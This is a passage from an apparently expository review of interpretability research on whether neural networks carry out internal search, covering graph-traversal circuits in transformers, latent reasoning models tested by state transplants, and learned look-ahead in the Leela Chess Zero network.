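The first layer copies the source of each link to the position of its destination and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, an attention head finds the link that enters the current node and copies that link's source to the last position. On the chain above, the last position would collect E, D, C, B and then A. Because the first layer is used for setup, the model can climb five links. A appears only on the last step, so there is no earlier draft of the answer to improve.

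The evidence is strong because the account predicts which node each layer should write. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the predicted height above the goal. If the head writes only that node, the swap should not affect performance. For routes of up to five links, the model performed nearly as well as before. The result also counts against the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that models trained on small problems would not rediscover textbook algorithms. In this model, training stored a copy of the same step in five successive layers.

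For longer routes, the model climbs from several nodes in parallel, stores the partial routes at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them later. Replacing the states at those positions after layer four did not affect routes of up to four links and barely affected five-link routes, but it made the model considerably worse at longer ones, which again fits the proposed mechanism.

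Climbing a tree from the goal involves no choice, because every node has only one parent. The model's fallback for difficult cases looks more like search. The last two layers favour children of the current node that lead to further nodes over dead ends. They do this by addition, with each link that doesn't leave the current node raising the score of its source and lowering the score of its destination. Children with children of their own therefore score higher. This ranking is useful, but the layers produce it without checking whether any child leads to the goal.

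Large language models seem to manage only a few such steps unless they write them down. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on star graphs, in which branches of equal length extend from a central start node. Each model had to name the first node on the correct branch in a single pass, and local cues didn't help because the branches look alike near the start. Each training run used only one branch length. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, while fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous because a model passed at a given length if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

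Language models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems did no better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones. The models could evidently carry out more steps than they could learn from scratch. Xu and colleagues also found that most errors on longer problems named a node on the correct branch, as one would expect if the models worked back from the goal and stopped too early. However, the researchers examined attention only in the small transformer, where it concentrated on the route back to the start. A model taught to write out the steps solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

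### Spreading through the graph over added positions

The most detailed case of search-like computation comes from Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on 400,000 problems. Each problem listed the links of a graph, and the model had to identify which of two candidate nodes could be reached from a start node. The correct candidate was three to six links, or hops, away in training and seven to twelve in the main test. Two of the versions were latent models, which feed their last hidden state back in as input, as Coconut does. These two models were trained on the final answers without being shown the steps.

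| Version | What comes before the answer | Accuracy at 3–6 hops | Accuracy at 7–12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Lowest, and varies between runs | Well below the latent models |
| Written reasoning | The route in words | High, but falls with length | Lowest |
| Pause | Six copies of one learned token | Close to the latent models | Well below the latent models |
| Full latent | Six fed-back states, with the prompt still available | Nearly perfect | Slightly below the bottleneck |
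| Bottleneck latent | Six fed-back states, which are all the answer can use | Nearly perfect | Highest |

The direct and pause models relied heavily on a local cue, the number of links into each candidate. In the training graphs, correct candidates tended to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones. Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference by redirecting one or two links that were not on the route. The right answer stayed the same, but both models became much less accurate. The written-reasoning model instead relied on the number of links at the start's neighbours, and changing that number altered both its first written step and its answer. Neither change had much effect on the latent models.

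The other models may have done worse on the longer problems partly because those graphs came from a different generator. It built two parts of equal size, so the familiar shortcuts may have stopped working. The latent models handled both the extra length and the new generator, which is still good evidence that they had learned something more general.

Cheng and Zhang compared the models' internal states with the sets of nodes at each distance from the start. In the bottleneck model, later states corresponded to more distant sets. This was only a correlation, so they tested it by copying states from one run into another.

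Suppose two chains are r→a1→a2→a3→a4 and s→b1→b2→b3→b4, and the question is whether r leads to a4 or b4. The experimenter makes a second prompt by swapping the destinations of the second links. The route from r becomes r→a1→b2→b3→b4, which changes the answer from a4 to b4. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and copies one fed-back state from the second run into the first. The remaining steps of the first run still use the links in the original prompt.

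If the copied state has reached only a1, the answer should not change, because both runs go through a1. If it has reached b2, the model should continue along the original links to b3 and b4 and give the other answer. Copying the state should therefore start to change the answer at a later step when the swap is deeper. Cheng and Zhang found this pattern clearly in the bottleneck model, less clearly in the full latent model, and not at all in the pause model.

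The timing shows that the early states don't simply contain the final answer. If they did, copying an early state would change the answer no matter how deep the swap was. Sesodia and colleagues ran a similar test on looped transformers, and only one of five models continued from the copied position along its own links.

The bottleneck model has six steps for up to twelve hops, so it must sometimes cover more than one hop per step. It also kept its accuracy with five or seven steps.

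Next, Cheng and Zhang looked for the parts that do this work. They removed attention heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average, as long as the model's answers stayed mostly the same. Eight of the 20 parts remained. On other problems with seven to twelve hops, these eight gave the same answer as the full model 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 52.7% when the researchers removed these eight and 55.8% when they kept eight random parts instead, both close to chance for two options. The eight parts also preserved most of the transplant effect. Copying the state increased the share of changed answers by up to 63.9 percentage points, compared with 69.9 in the full model.

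One head in the last layer retrieves the links. Its keys carry the node each link leaves and its values carry the node it enters, so a query from the current state can match "b2" and retrieve "b3". The last layer's MLP and the residual stream put the result into the next state. Several heads in the same layer also match the state against the two candidates. Giving these heads a query from a run that started on the other chain reduced support for the correct candidate. Swapping the candidates' places in the graph also reduced it, but making both changes restored it.

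This model's recurrence runs over added positions rather than over depth. Each fed-back state occupies a new position after the prompt and passes through all four layers, which keep their different functions. The model therefore gets extra rounds much as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning, except that it passes on a vector instead of a word. These results provide no evidence about whether successive layers of an ordinary transformer repeat a search step in one pass. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether looped models learn the same procedure.

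The circuit mostly computes which nodes can be reached from the start, spreading in every direction without favouring nodes that look promising. The final matching step is a very small search, in which the circuit evaluates two candidates supplied by the prompt and selects one.

### Similar patterns without recurrence

Researchers have also found signs of graph search in models that don't need it. The claim that Coconut explores many paths in parallel rests partly on decoding the states it feeds back into itself. These states at first show several possible next nodes and later give more weight to the right ones. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern in GPT-2. They then found the same pattern in a control model with no recurrence, which they had trained with fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back states.

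The states also had little effect on the answers. Removing them lowered Coconut's accuracy on graph problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%. When Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different prompt, restoring its original states at the added positions recovered none of its original behaviour, but restoring them at the prompt positions did recover it. This suggests that the model had computed the answer while processing the prompt.

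Greatly amplifying certain directions in the states could still change the answer, so Aswal and colleagues describe the influence of such states as a matter of degree. But changes that large may push the model outside its normal range. On arithmetic problems, removing the states reduced Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same contrast between tasks.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found a similar shortcut in four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's method. Removing the fed-back states reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the final answer was already the leading node before the first added step. In models trained from scratch, however, the states gave weight to both the correct next node and its alternatives, and removing the states from a two-layer model reduced its accuracy from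 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between two answers would be more accurate than that, so the removal may also have disrupted how the model produced its output.

These studies are compatible with Cheng and Zhang's results. Pretrained models can often find the answer in the prompt before the added steps begin, so training does little to make them use those steps. Cheng and Zhang trained from scratch, and their bottleneck prevented the model from using the prompt directly when it produced the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that a model's shape also affects whether it relies on the added steps. With about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% and depended on its added steps, while a narrow 12-layer model scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. A decoded list of possible nodes is therefore weak evidence of search. The transplant results are much stronger evidence because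 they show that the state guides later steps and when it does so.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has real alternatives to compare, and the network in Leela Chess Zero was not designed to make interpretability research easy. The full program combines this network with an explicit tree search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one pass.

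They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. Each had a single winning line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They made a small change to the board, then copied the network's resulting state for one square into its run on the original board. Copying the state for the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the less relevant squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower it only to 37%.

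One attention head appears to carry this information back to the first move. Removing the single connection through which the first move's square reads from the third move's square reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the head had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

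Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Their attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. These interventions are good evidence that the network uses future moves. But the researchers say they did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

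*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Both affected the network's choice of move, but the seventh was hard to decode and seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The effects depended strongly on which moves shared a destination square. The same head responded to similar patterns of squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests a reusable mechanism.

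Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This shows that the later moves of both lines matter, but not necessarily that the network compares the lines internally, because when two moves share almost all the probability, weakening one strengthens the other in the final softmax.

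Even so, this is the closest of these cases to internal search. The network represents more than one possible continuation, uses later moves to score earlier ones, and selects a move from the scores. The evidence for search is weakest on evaluation. The scores might come from a general criterion, such as the quality of the position each line leads to, or from a large collection of familiar tactical patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching them had no clear effect, which fits poorly with search because a chess search has to consider replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may just have been obvious.

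The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose another move. Sandmann and colleagues examined 8,648 puzzles whose solution appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the output. The future moves were still decodable, and interventions on them affected the correct move. The network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. Yet when it evaluated the position after each move separately, it gave the correct move the better chance of winning in 97.0% of these puzzles.

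To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers shifted the state after layer 13 in a direction that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, far more than expected from random directions. The training targets didn't favor the safer moves in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's targets, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. A preference for safe play that works in ordinary games probably carried over to unusual ones.

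Such a habit doesn't require an internal objective. The steering experiment changes which moves the network prefers, but not how it evaluates the position at the end of a particular line. To show that the network is searching, researchers would have to change that evaluation while leaving the represented moves alone, then check whether the first move changed accordingly.
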